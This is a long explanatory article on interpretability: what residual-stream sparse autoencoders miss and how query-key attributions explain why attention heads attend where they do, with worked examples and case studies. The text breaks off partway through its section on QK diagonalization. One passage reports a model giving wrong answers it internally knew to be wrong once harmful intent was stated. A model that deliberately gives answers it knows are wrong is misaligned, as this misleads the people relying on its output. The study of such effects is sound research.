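# Computation missed by residual-stream dictionaries: attention, cross-layer and distributed mechanisms

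## What a residual-stream dictionary records and what it leaves out

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that interpretability researchers train on a language model's internal activations. Each activation is a long list of numbers with no evident meaning. The autoencoder reconstructs it from a few components in a large learned set, called a dictionary. Many of these components respond to something a person can name, such as a title before a surname. A residual-stream dictionary describes the vector that carries information through the model's layers, at a single layer and one token at a time.

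A residual-stream dictionary records what the model represents at a given point. It captures the results of earlier computation but not the steps that produced them, in which the model draws on some earlier words and ignores others, moves information between positions, and builds some representations over several layers. Researchers have developed other methods to recover these steps.

### The transformer in outline

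Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector called an embedding, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts, an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the vector it received:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

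The running vector h is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs, so information that one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. The vector at layer 20 does not by itself show what each earlier layer contributed, because different contributions can have the same sum.

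MLP layers process information within a single token position, and attention layers carry it between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs separately. For each token i, a head first computes a score against every token j up to and including i. Leaving aside scaling, normalisation and positional terms, the score is

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

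Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, W_Q produces the "query" on the side of the current token, and W_K produces the "key" on the side of the token it may read from. A softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 over three tokens give weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. These weights form the attention pattern. Finally the head writes a weighted mixture into the stream at position i:

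output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head reads from, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. Chris Olah gives an example in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). A plain copying head and an "induction" head have the same kind of OV circuit, which turns the presence of X into a push to output X. They differ in the QK circuit, because the induction head attends more to tokens whose predecessor matches the current token. If the text contains "Aunt Sally" and the current token is a second "Aunt", an induction head reads from "Sally".

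Attention heads are harder to inspect than single neurons. According to a 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for interpretability research, this is because heads have high rank, combine two different circuits, and are active across a whole context window.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Interpretability researchers usually assume that a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space. The residual stream has limited room for these directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Models appear to use superposition, which means they represent more features than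 there are dimensions by letting the directions overlap.

Two features that share a dimension can still be recovered accurately when they are rare and the decoder is nonlinear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible example. The first feature is written as +1 and the second as −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that takes positive values for the first feature and negative values for the second is wrong only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², and the decoder explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. At p = 0.01 that share is about 99 per cent, whereas the best linear decoder explains 50 per cent however rare the features are.

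A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the same idea in reverse, to a model whose features nobody knows in advance. Given an activation h, it computes

z = σ(Uh + b) (the encoder)

ĥ = Dz + c (the decoder)

where z has many more entries than h and the nonlinearity σ sets most of them to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is the direction that this latent contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. In its classic form, training minimises

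‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error, the right-hand term penalises the total activity of the latents, and λ sets the balance between them. A common variant called TopK drops the activity penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. The main experiment in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) takes 512-dimensional activations from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and reconstructs each from 64 active latents out of 4,096.

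This objective rewards reconstructing h accurately from few latents. It does not depend on how the model produced h or what the model does with it. Whether a given latent matches a feature that the model uses is a separate empirical question, which is why "latent" and "feature" are different terms.

Four measures recur in this literature.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | average of ‖h − ĥ‖² | Distance between activation and copy |
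| Variance explained | 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance of h) | Share of the activation's variation that the copy retains |
| L0 | average number of nonzero entries in z | Latents active per token; lower means sparser |
| Loss recovered | (L_zero − L_copy) ÷ (L_zero − L_clean) | Share of the model's predictive performance that survives the swap of h for ĥ |

In the last row, L is the model's prediction error, or loss, measured with the true activation (clean), with the copy in its place, and with the activation set to zero. Zeroing the activation raises the loss so much that high scores are easy to get. If the clean loss is 3.0 and the zeroed loss is 11.0, a copy that raises the loss to 3.4 still scores 95 per cent. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of zero, and Shi and colleagues warn that scores with different baselines are not comparable.

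A dictionary can miss part of a model's computation in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can fail to reconstruct some of the activation. It can reconstruct all of the activation without describing the operation that connects one site in the model to another. Or a description of that operation can be available, but in units that do not match the model's own, as when one persistent feature appears as a separate latent at every layer.

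### The unreconstructed remainder

Of what a dictionary leaves out, researchers have measured the difference e = h − ĥ the most, sometimes under the name "dark matter". Shi and colleagues cite early figures from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, whose 2024 dictionaries for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance at each of three sizes. Also in 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries would close the gap. Error fell with size along a power law, but the curve fitted well only with an added constant, representing error that extra latents would not remove. They proposed that activations contain a component without the kind of structure a sparse dictionary can exploit. As a control, they fitted dictionaries to random Gaussian data of the same dimension, where error hardly fell with size (an exponent of about −0.04, against −0.26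 for activations of GPT-2 small).

Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated the floor on unexplained variance at one site, layer 20 of the open model Gemma 2 9B. They fitted the unexplained share as 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. On that curve, increasing the number of latents from 16,000 to a million reduces the unexplained share from about 31 to 22 per cent, and no dictionary of this type gets below 18.6 per cent. The floor is extrapolated beyond the sizes measured, so Shi and colleagues are right to treat it as a property of the fitted curve rather than a proven limit on every method.

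In the same study, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the remainder (the error vector) from the activation with a linear regression, and got R² values between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was easier to predict, with R² values of 0.70 to 0.95. The remainder is therefore far from pure noise. Large dictionaries also tend to fail on the same tokens as small ones. These results don't identify the missing features, and some of the remainder may come from the fitting procedure, because the penalty on total activity shrinks latents below their proper values, some latents never fire, and rare features are hard to learn.

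Variance is a poor guide to importance, so it is harder to say how much the remainder matters for behaviour. Braun and colleagues (2024) found an SAE that had devoted 593 latents to the highest-variance direction at one site, although that direction had no functional effect after the first token. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a large effect from a component with little variance. They split the vectors for various concepts into a small component tied to the words the model is disposed to produce, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance at the median, and the rest. Swapping in another concept's small component brought that concept into the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. The experiment used proprietary models and, according to Shi and colleagues, has no known replication. It also did not test whether an SAE would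 lose the small component. Still, a dictionary that explains 90 per cent of the variance could in principle drop a component like this without the 90 per cent figure revealing the loss.

### Complete inventories and an unknown operation

Suppose all of this were solved, and we had an error-free dictionary before and after every layer, with latents that match the model's features exactly. Suppose also that a prompt mentions the city of Lyon at tokens 4 and 9. At token 15, the inventory before some attention layer contains nothing about Lyon, and the inventory after it includes an active latent for "output Lyon next".

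Several mechanisms could produce exactly these lists. An induction head might read from token 4, because the word before token 4 is the same as the word at token 15. A different head might read from token 9, because it attends to the most recent place name. Or two heads might each contribute half of the total output. In the formula above, the dictionaries fix the layer's input vectors xⱼ and its total output, but they don't fix the attention weights and OV matrices of the individual heads, and many combinations of these give the same total.

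The difference has consequences as soon as the prompt changes. With "Turin" at token 9 in place of the second "Lyon", the induction head still yields Lyon, whereas the head that favours recent place names yields Turin. One might object that a patient observer with inventories for thousands of prompts could work out the rule from the pattern of cases. Often that is true. But if one model uses a single head and another splits the same rule evenly between two, their inventories agree on every prompt whatsoever, and only an intervention separates them: deleting one head removes the whole effect in one model and half of it in the other. (Researchers suspect that real models share behaviours among heads in this way and speak of attention superposition.)

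MLP layers raise a similar problem within a token. Lists of the active latents before and after an MLP layer do not show which earlier latents, or what combination of them, triggered a new one.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a case in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that is close to the thought experiment. They asked the model to answer yes or no to the statement that a banana is yellow, and then to the statement that it is red. Tracing back from the answer, they reached a latent for plausible properties of things in the yellow case and one for discordant statements in the red case. Both latents received strong input from latents on the token "banana". Those inputs differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers. Different heads carried the information, with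 one set attending to "banana" when the colour fitted and another when it clashed. Swapping the colour in the queries of these heads alone could turn "Yes" into "No". A list of the latents active at "banana" would therefore have left out the step that decided the answer. Kamath and colleagues judge that for many prompts, the most important part of the computation is which head carried the information and why it attended where it did.

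### Units that do not match the model's

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a feature that layer 5 writes stays in the stream at every later layer until something cancels it. If each layer has its own dictionary, each one has to learn that feature again. In a 30-layer model, one piece of computation may then appear as about twenty-five latents, and a diagram of the computation fills up with links that show only that the feature was carried forward unchanged. Each dictionary is correct about its own layer, but it is a mistake to treat "this feature at this layer" as a separate unit of computation. Some features may also form jointly over several layers, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. A single-layer dictionary then captures only one stage of that process, which looks like a complete feature.

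Mismatched units can also arise within one layer, even when reconstruction is perfect. One example is a failure called absorption, which Shi and colleagues explain using an argument by Chanin and colleagues (2025). Let w₁ be the direction for "begins with S" and w₂, at right angles to it, the direction for the word "short". The natural dictionary has a latent for each, and both fire on the token "short", with a total activity of 2. If the latent for "short" instead writes w₁ + w₂, the latent for "begins with S" can stay silent on that token. Reconstruction is still exact but total activity falls to 1, so the sparsity penalty favours this version, even though its "begins with S" latent misses "short". Chanin and colleagues found this failure in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. A latent that tracked words beginning with S fairly well did not fire on "short", and a latent for that particular word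 carried the first-letter information instead. Deleting the word latent cut the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 logits (the raw scores behind its output probabilities), while no other latent had an effect above 0.5.

Good scores are limited evidence that a dictionary has found the directions that make up the activations. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents on them. Two common designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. On real activations, they compared ordinary dictionaries with versions in which they froze part of the dictionary at its random starting values or barely let it change. The restricted versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90 on a standard test of how well a verbal description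 predicts a latent's activity. This small gap is stronger evidence against the test than against dictionaries, because Makelov and colleagues (2025) found a wide gap between trained dictionaries and one with a frozen random decoder when they used a causal test on a well-studied grammatical task.

### What the dictionaries do well

The field had been held back because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and methods such as principal component analysis return no more directions than the activation has dimensions. SAEs solved this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs find candidate features without a predefined list of labels, and that by mid-2024 they worked on models with billions of parameters. It leaves open whether they can provide complete mechanistic understanding.

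There is good evidence that the latents reflect something the model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on a transformer that had learned chess from move transcripts, where the true state of the board is known. Using the best dictionary, they reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on the same network with random weights. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of each board property, reached 0.98, so the dictionaries captured much, but not all, of the available information. Marks and colleagues (2025) accounted for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject-verb agreement with about 100 latents, but needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. However, they had to keep the dictionaries' reconstruction errors in the computation, and removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted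 the model.

The dictionaries have a more modest record as practical tools. Shi and colleagues report two comparisons from 2025. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs were not competitive with simpler methods, such as prompting and probes, for steering a model and detecting concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on SAE latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression, even when data were scarce or labels unreliable, where one might have expected them to help.

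For studying mechanisms, the main value of residual-stream dictionaries may be that they help explain attention scores. An attention score is a product of two residual-stream vectors, so a dictionary that breaks both vectors into named parts also breaks the score into a term for each pair of parts. Kamath and colleagues used residual-stream SAEs for this reason in their account of the banana heads. They had also tried dictionaries that replace the attention layers or decompose their outputs, but the errors of those methods accumulated from layer to layer until they dominated the explanation.

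## Why a head attends where it does

The score that an attention head gives to a pair of tokens is the dot product of a query from the current token i and a key from the token j that it may read from:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

The score is bilinear, which means it is linear in xᵢ for a fixed key and linear in xⱼ for a fixed query. When xᵢ and xⱼ are both sums, the score expands term by term, just as (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd.

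### The score as a sum over pairs of latents

A residual-stream SAE supplies the two sums. Let zₐ be the activation of latent a at the query position, y_b the activation of latent b at the key position, and dₐ and d_b the directions that these latents contribute. Then

xᵢ = Σₐ zₐ dₐ + c + eᵢ

xⱼ = Σ_b y_b d_b + c + eⱼ

where c is the decoder's constant bias and e is the part of each vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Substituting both into the score gives

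score(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b zₐ y_b (dₐᵀ W_QK d_b) + terms containing c or e.

The terms add up exactly to the true score because the sum includes the errors. The quantity in brackets is the interaction weight of a pair of latents. It depends only on the head and the dictionary, so it is the same for every prompt. The prompt determines which latents are active and how strongly.

| Query side | Key side | Sum of the terms | Interpretation |
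|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | Latents | Σₐ Σ_b zₐ y_b dₐᵀ W_QK d_b | Matches and clashes between named parts of the two tokens |
| Bias | Latents | Σ_b y_b cᵀ W_QK d_b | A standing preference for certain keys, whatever the current token |
| Latents and bias | Bias | Σₐ zₐ dₐᵀ W_QK c + cᵀ W_QK c | The same amount for every key |
| Error on either side | Any | eᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + (xᵢ − eᵢ)ᵀ W_QK eⱼ | Unexplained |

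The terms with the bias on the key side don't affect the attention pattern, because they add the same constant to all of a query's scores and a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For the same reason, the sign of a score means little by itself. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) found that the scores between latents in the open model Llama 3.1 8B were negative on average at almost every layer. The model's heads still attend normally, since a key with a score of −1 gets more attention than one with a score of −3.

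Reconstruction errors affect the attention score twice, through the query and through the key. If a dictionary shrinks every latent's contribution by a tenth, the pair terms shrink to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of their proper size, and the missing 19 per cent moves into the unexplained row.

Two features of real models complicate the formula. Most models normalise the residual stream before the head reads it, so Kamath and colleagues first pass each latent's direction through a linear version of that step. Many models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. W_QK then becomes W_Qᵀ R W_K, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. The expansion still holds for any one pair of positions, but the interaction weights change with distance, so the score depends on positional information that neither residual-stream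 vector contains.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt contains the words "red" and "seven", and a colour should follow the current token. The current token has two active latents, "colour expected" with activation 2 and "inside a question" with activation 1. The token "red" has one active latent, "colour word", and "seven" has one, "number word", both with activation 1. The head's interaction weights give the following contributions.

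| Query latent | Key latent | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour expected (2) | Colour word on "red" (1) | +1 | +2 |
| Inside a question (1) | Colour word on "red" (1) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Colour expected (2) | Number word on "seven" (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Inside a question (1) | Number word on "seven" (1) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The score is 2.5 for "red" and 0.5 for "seven". A softmax over the two gives "red" a weight of 0.88 and "seven" a weight of 0.12. The "inside a question" latent adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't change the weights.

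Suppose the weight in the top row changes from +1 to −1 and everything else stays the same. The score for "red" falls to −1.5 while the score for "seven" stays at 0.5, so the attention weights swap to 0.12 for "red" and 0.88 for "seven", and the head now attends mostly to "seven". The same latents are still active on the same tokens with the same strengths, so a list of active latents can't distinguish the two heads, but the interaction weight can.

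*The self hating attention head*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a head in GPT-2 small that attends from "red" to "green" and "blue" but not to another "red". Its scores depend almost entirely on the symmetric part of W_QK, which gives a token x a score of Σ λₖ(pₖᵀx)² with itself, where the pₖ are the eigenvectors of this symmetric part and the λₖ its eigenvalues. Negative eigenvalues lower this score, and 33 of the 64 are negative. Shrinking the negative eigenvalues raised the scores between identical tokens, while words of the same category still matched.

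The example also shows a limit of the method. Adding a third token with a score of 5 lowers the weight on "red" from 0.88 to 0.08, although none of the terms that make up the score for "red" has changed. Explaining why a head attended to one position may therefore require explaining why it did not attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues have the terms for every position, including the negative ones, but they must search by hand for the inhibitory terms that mattered. The problem remained in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presented an interactive tool for studying heads. Luger and colleagues point out that, because they examine one query and one key at a time, they would not see a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", which a head could follow simply by giving A's keys higher scores.

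### The number of pairs

With 100 active latents on each side, the expansion has 100 × 100 = 10,000 latent pairs for a single head and a single pair of positions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs of positions, so a full expansion would have about 7 billion terms. Kamath and colleagues read only the largest terms, with a verbal label for each latent. This method is practical only for someone who already knows which head and which two positions to examine.

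The count is even larger for an analysis that uses only the weights and no prompt. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses dictionaries with 24,576 latents, which allow about 604 million query-key pairs. For each attention output to be explained, it takes a set of key latents and picks the 100 query latents that score highest with each, which leaves 10,000 candidate pairs. This keeps the pairs that attract attention and discards the strongly negative ones, so it would miss the suppression in the GPT-2 head above. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a small number of query-key components directly.

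Liu and Deng provide independent evidence that interaction weights predict what heads do. They computed the weights for dictionaries of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models without running any text, then selected latents that, according to the weights, should send nearly all of some head's attention to a few partners. They deleted each latent while the model processed a prompt, and compared the effect on that head's attention with the effect of deleting another latent of similar size that was active on the same token. Across the test runs, the median ratio of the first effect to the second ranged from 43 to 2,161. For latents that should attract attention as keys, it ranged from 9 to 37. The tests used extreme latents, on the prompts that activated them most. Liu and Deng also deleted only one latent at a time, so the results are weaker evidence about any particular pair.

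### From single heads to a whole computation

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how much each active latent contributed to later latents and to the output. Anthropic's earlier graphs treated the attention patterns as fixed and added up the contributions of all heads, so a link between two tokens showed neither which heads had carried it nor why they had attended there. Kamath and colleagues give every link a set of "head loadings", one number for each head, to show which heads carried it. To show why those heads attended there, they add the list of pair terms, which they call a QK attribution.

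Take a source latent at position j, with activation a_s and direction v_s, and a target latent at position i in the next layer, with activation a_t and direction v_t. The link between them has one part that runs through the attention heads, one through the MLP and one through the residual connection. The share of a single head is

loading = a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) · Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the head's attention weight from i to j, and the bracket measures how far the head turns the source direction into the target direction. Strong attention alone does not make a head important. With a_s = 2 and a_t = 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a bracket of 0.1 has a loading of 0.18. A head with an attention weight of 0.2 and a bracket of 1.5 has a loading of 0.6. Researchers use the loadings to find the heads that mattered, and then the QK attributions to find out what produced the factor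 Aᵢⱼ in those heads.

The formula works only if the source and the target are one layer apart. In the earlier graphs they could be many layers apart, and information could pass through a chain of heads between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, each layer has 13 routes, counting the residual connection that bypasses the heads. Over ten layers that makes 13¹⁰ routes, or about 138 billion, without counting the different tokens a route could pass through.

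Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing a dictionary at every layer, which they call checkpointing. Each link then ends at the next layer, so it can't run through more than one head in sequence, although several heads in the same layer can still share it. They use residual-stream SAEs, which accumulated less error than either multi-token transcoders (which replace the attention layers) or SAEs on the attention outputs.

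This choice makes influence through the MLP layers harder to calculate. A transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, makes the influence of one latent on another linear when the attention patterns are held constant. Between residual-stream latents, the influence passes through the MLP's own nonlinearity, so Kamath and colleagues have to approximate it with gradients at the activations of one prompt. They acknowledge that the resulting attributions may be hard to interpret, or may hold only for that prompt.

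Their case studies all concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and other researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations noted that nobody had yet reproduced the attention method on an open model. A team at Fudan University has since built a related tool that adds attention to attribution graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

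### Induction

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original attribution graph had a strong direct link from the "Sally" latents on the word "Sally" to the output. This link showed that the model had copied the name, but not why it had attended to that token.

Kamath and colleagues used the head loadings to narrow the question to a small set of heads. In these heads, they found that a preference for any name added to a preference for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents on the token "Sally" in the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. They changed only the keys, so that the information available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to intervene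 on many heads because other heads partly compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

For this to work, the token "Sally" must already contain the information that "Aunt" came before it. A different group of heads copied that information forward by one token. Their scores came mainly from "first name" latents on the query side and "title preceding a name" latents on the key side. Kamath and colleagues left out the role of position here, but position probably matters, since a text may contain several titles with names, and each name should attend to the nearest title.

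A variant of the prompt, about "Aunt Mary Sue", shows that one head can match on several things at once. Haiku correctly continues a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The query latent for "Mary" interacted with the key latent for "token after Mary", and the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents on the two sides interacted with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" in the query with the aunt latent in the key, were weak. If the head compared tokens along only one direction, it would multiply a single number from the query by a single number from the key, so large values for both matching pairs would make the cross terms large too. The matrix of interactions therefore has a rank of at least 2. Other terms also contributed, including the query-side bias, which produced a preference for names.

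The match can also be between words that rhyme rather than identical words. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. The largest term paired a query latent for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key latent for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copied the same thing as in literal induction, and only its query-key side was looser.

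For the French version of the prompt "the opposite of 'small' is", the earlier graphs showed that latents for smallness led to latents for largeness, but not what turned one into the other. Kamath and colleagues traced these links to a limited group of heads and weakened the "opposite" latents in those heads' queries. Haiku became much less likely to predict "grand" and began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible". Weakening the "adjective" latents in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

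### Multiple-choice answers

When asked in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers "B". Kamath and colleagues found that the heads that carry the letter attended to tokens with an active "correct answer" latent. Part of the attention score came from the query-side bias, so these heads always favour correct answers. Another part came from query latents that signal that a multiple-choice answer is due. Intervening only on the key side, they weakened the "correct answer" latent on the tokens of option B, and in further runs also inserted it on option A or C. They report that the changes in Haiku's answer supported this account.

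The next step would be to explain how the "correct answer" latent arises. The graph linked it to latents for 1945 as the end of the war and to latents on the relevant words of the question. It went no further because error nodes, which represent the parts of the activations that the dictionary did not reconstruct, hid the inputs from other tokens. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a common obstacle in attribution graphs.

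A later note from Anthropic shows that inhibition in such heads can keep a model from giving a correct answer it represents. Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance, when researchers added a statement of harmful intent before each question. The "correct answer" latent was still more active on the correct option in 93 per cent of cases. A residual-stream dictionary would therefore have shown that the model had the right answer, even though it often gave the wrong one.

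A query latent that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" interacted negatively with key latents for harmful content. The interaction weight was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean of 1,000 random pairs in the same head. In the attention scores, these negative terms offset the positive ones from the "correct answer" latent, so the heads attended about equally to both options and often slightly more to the wrong one. Weakening the "refuse and redirect" latent brought accuracy back to 93 per cent, even when the researchers weakened it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The "refuse and redirect" latent had no significant interaction with the "correct answer" latent.

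The account has gaps on the key side. Weakening the harm latent on the correct option did not reliably restore the answer, whereas strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. The researchers also could not fully describe how unreconstructed parts of the activations interacted with the "refuse and redirect" latent.

A more general objection is that a token in a language model has no access to later tokens, so if the options come before the question, nothing at an option's position can mark it as correct. *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this case on three Llama 3 models, each with a different type of question. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 98.6 per cent on easy science questions with the question first and 91.8 per cent with the options first. In each model, nearly the same heads contributed most to the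 answer in both formats.

This rules out a "correct answer" latent as the only mechanism in the Llama models, but it does not conflict with the Haiku steering results, which came from the ordinary format. As the post acknowledges, two mechanisms can run through the same heads, and a list of heads is not enough to distinguish them. QK attributions for both formats might distinguish them, because they would show whether the same pairs of latents produced the attention.

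Luger and colleagues found some support for the idea that these heads do several related jobs when they examined one of Haiku's answer-selection heads on ordinary text. The examples that activated it most included no multiple-choice questions. In sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers, other latents took the place of "correct answer" and "answer due". The key latents marked some content as relevant, and the query latents indicated that matching content was about to follow. Many of these latents are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Their best guess is that the head has a single general function, but they looked at only a handful of examples and have no description of that function precise enough to test.

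### Heads that respond to agreement and heads that respond to conflict

The yes-or-no question about the colour of a banana is a real case of the sign change in the worked example. Kamath and colleagues call the heads that attend to "banana" when the colour fits concordance heads, and those that attend to it when the colour doesn't fit discordance heads. The pair of latents for yellow and banana raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, and the pair for red and banana did the reverse.

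The colour swap that turned "Yes" into "No" changed only one "red" latent and one "yellow" latent in the queries. It made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more to it. In other interventions, scaling the output of a single head of either kind could flip the answer. The concordance heads had to be scaled more to turn "No" into "Yes" than the discordance heads did to turn "Yes" into "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that the model accepts it only if every check passes but rejects it after one clear conflict. This would fit the asymmetry, but they have not tested it separately.

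The same heads also respond to arithmetic. For the statement 18 + 5 = 23, a latent for numbers at intervals of five was active on "23". Together with the "5" in the sum, it raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. With a 6 in place of the 5, both effects reversed. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the sum first and then compare it with the stated answer, but they found no clear evidence of this here or in the banana example. The heads seem to check whether the parts of a statement fit together rather than compute the answer.

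Luger and colleagues found another head in Haiku that responds to items that don't belong together. They generated 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one was in another country. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's query and key weights transform them, the average falls to −0.47, against +0.01 for cities in other countries, so the head attends less to the country's own cities.

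In ordinary text, this head was hard to interpret from the words alone. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The QK attribution explained this. Its largest term paired an "Ivory Coast" latent in the query with a "Zambian" latent in the key. An earlier head had copied Zambian information from the name of a Zambian charity to the word "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the names of the 51 other African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27, so the mismatch between countries accounts for part of the original weight but probably not all of it.

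### From one prompt to a general rule

A QK attribution explains one attention score on one prompt, and a rule inferred from it may not hold on other prompts. Luger and colleagues found an example in an early layer of Haiku, which splits a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776". One head attends from the second token to the first. On individual examples, the largest term in the attribution paired a latent for the three-digit ending with a latent for the token "1". This suggested that the head attends this way for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions had revealed this boundary.

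## Finding the components of query-key matching

A residual-stream dictionary reconstructs the whole residual stream, but an attention head computes its attention scores from only a small part of it. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head's queries and keys have 64. Much of what the dictionary describes is therefore irrelevant to a given head, and one simple matching rule may appear as hundreds of separate pairs of latents. Several groups have instead looked for the components of query-key matching directly in the queries, the keys or the matrix W_QK that connects them.

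### Dictionaries trained on the attention pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey's *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary learning* (2024) was an early attempt. It starts from the fact that once a key's score is so low that the softmax gives it an attention weight close to zero, further changes in the score make almost no difference. A dictionary that reconstructs queries and keys accurately therefore uses much of its capacity on variation that barely affects the attention pattern.

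Wynroe and Sharkey trained two dictionaries on the residual stream before an attention layer, one to predict the queries of all the layer's heads and one to predict the keys. They trained the dictionaries mainly so that these predictions would reproduce the layer's attention pattern. They then computed a weight for every combination of query latent, key latent and head, and trained a mask to delete as many of these weights as possible without changing the pattern.

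They tested the method on three layers of GPT-2 small. With 2,400 latents each for the query and key sides, of which 14 to 20 were active at a time, they closely reproduced the attention patterns. Dictionaries trained to reconstruct the queries and keys needed about 16,000 latents for comparable patterns, though that version had not been carefully tuned. Of the 69 million possible weights (2,400 × 2,400 × 12 heads), the mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000. Most of the weights it removed belonged to the 80 to 95 per cent of latents that had died in training, so removing them had no effect. Among the live latents, the mask removed 80 to 90 per cent of the weights.

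The researchers checked the method on a layer-10 head that earlier work had identified as copying names. As expected, the head's strongest pair included a key latent for names. A different query latent, active on titles that a name should follow, also raised attention to names, so at least two separate query latents contributed to the head's attention to the same token. The researchers could not interpret many of the other latents and pairs. The method also requires building the full table of weights before shrinking it, which may be impractical for larger models.

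### QK diagonalization

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Progress on Attention* (2025), tried to avoid the table of pairs altogether. In their method, QK diagonalization, each query latent can interact with only one key latent, its partner. One encoder turns a head's query vector into activations aₘ, another turns its key vector into activations bₘ, and the reconstructed score is

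ŝ(i, j) = Σₘ aₘ(qᵢ) bₘ(kⱼ).

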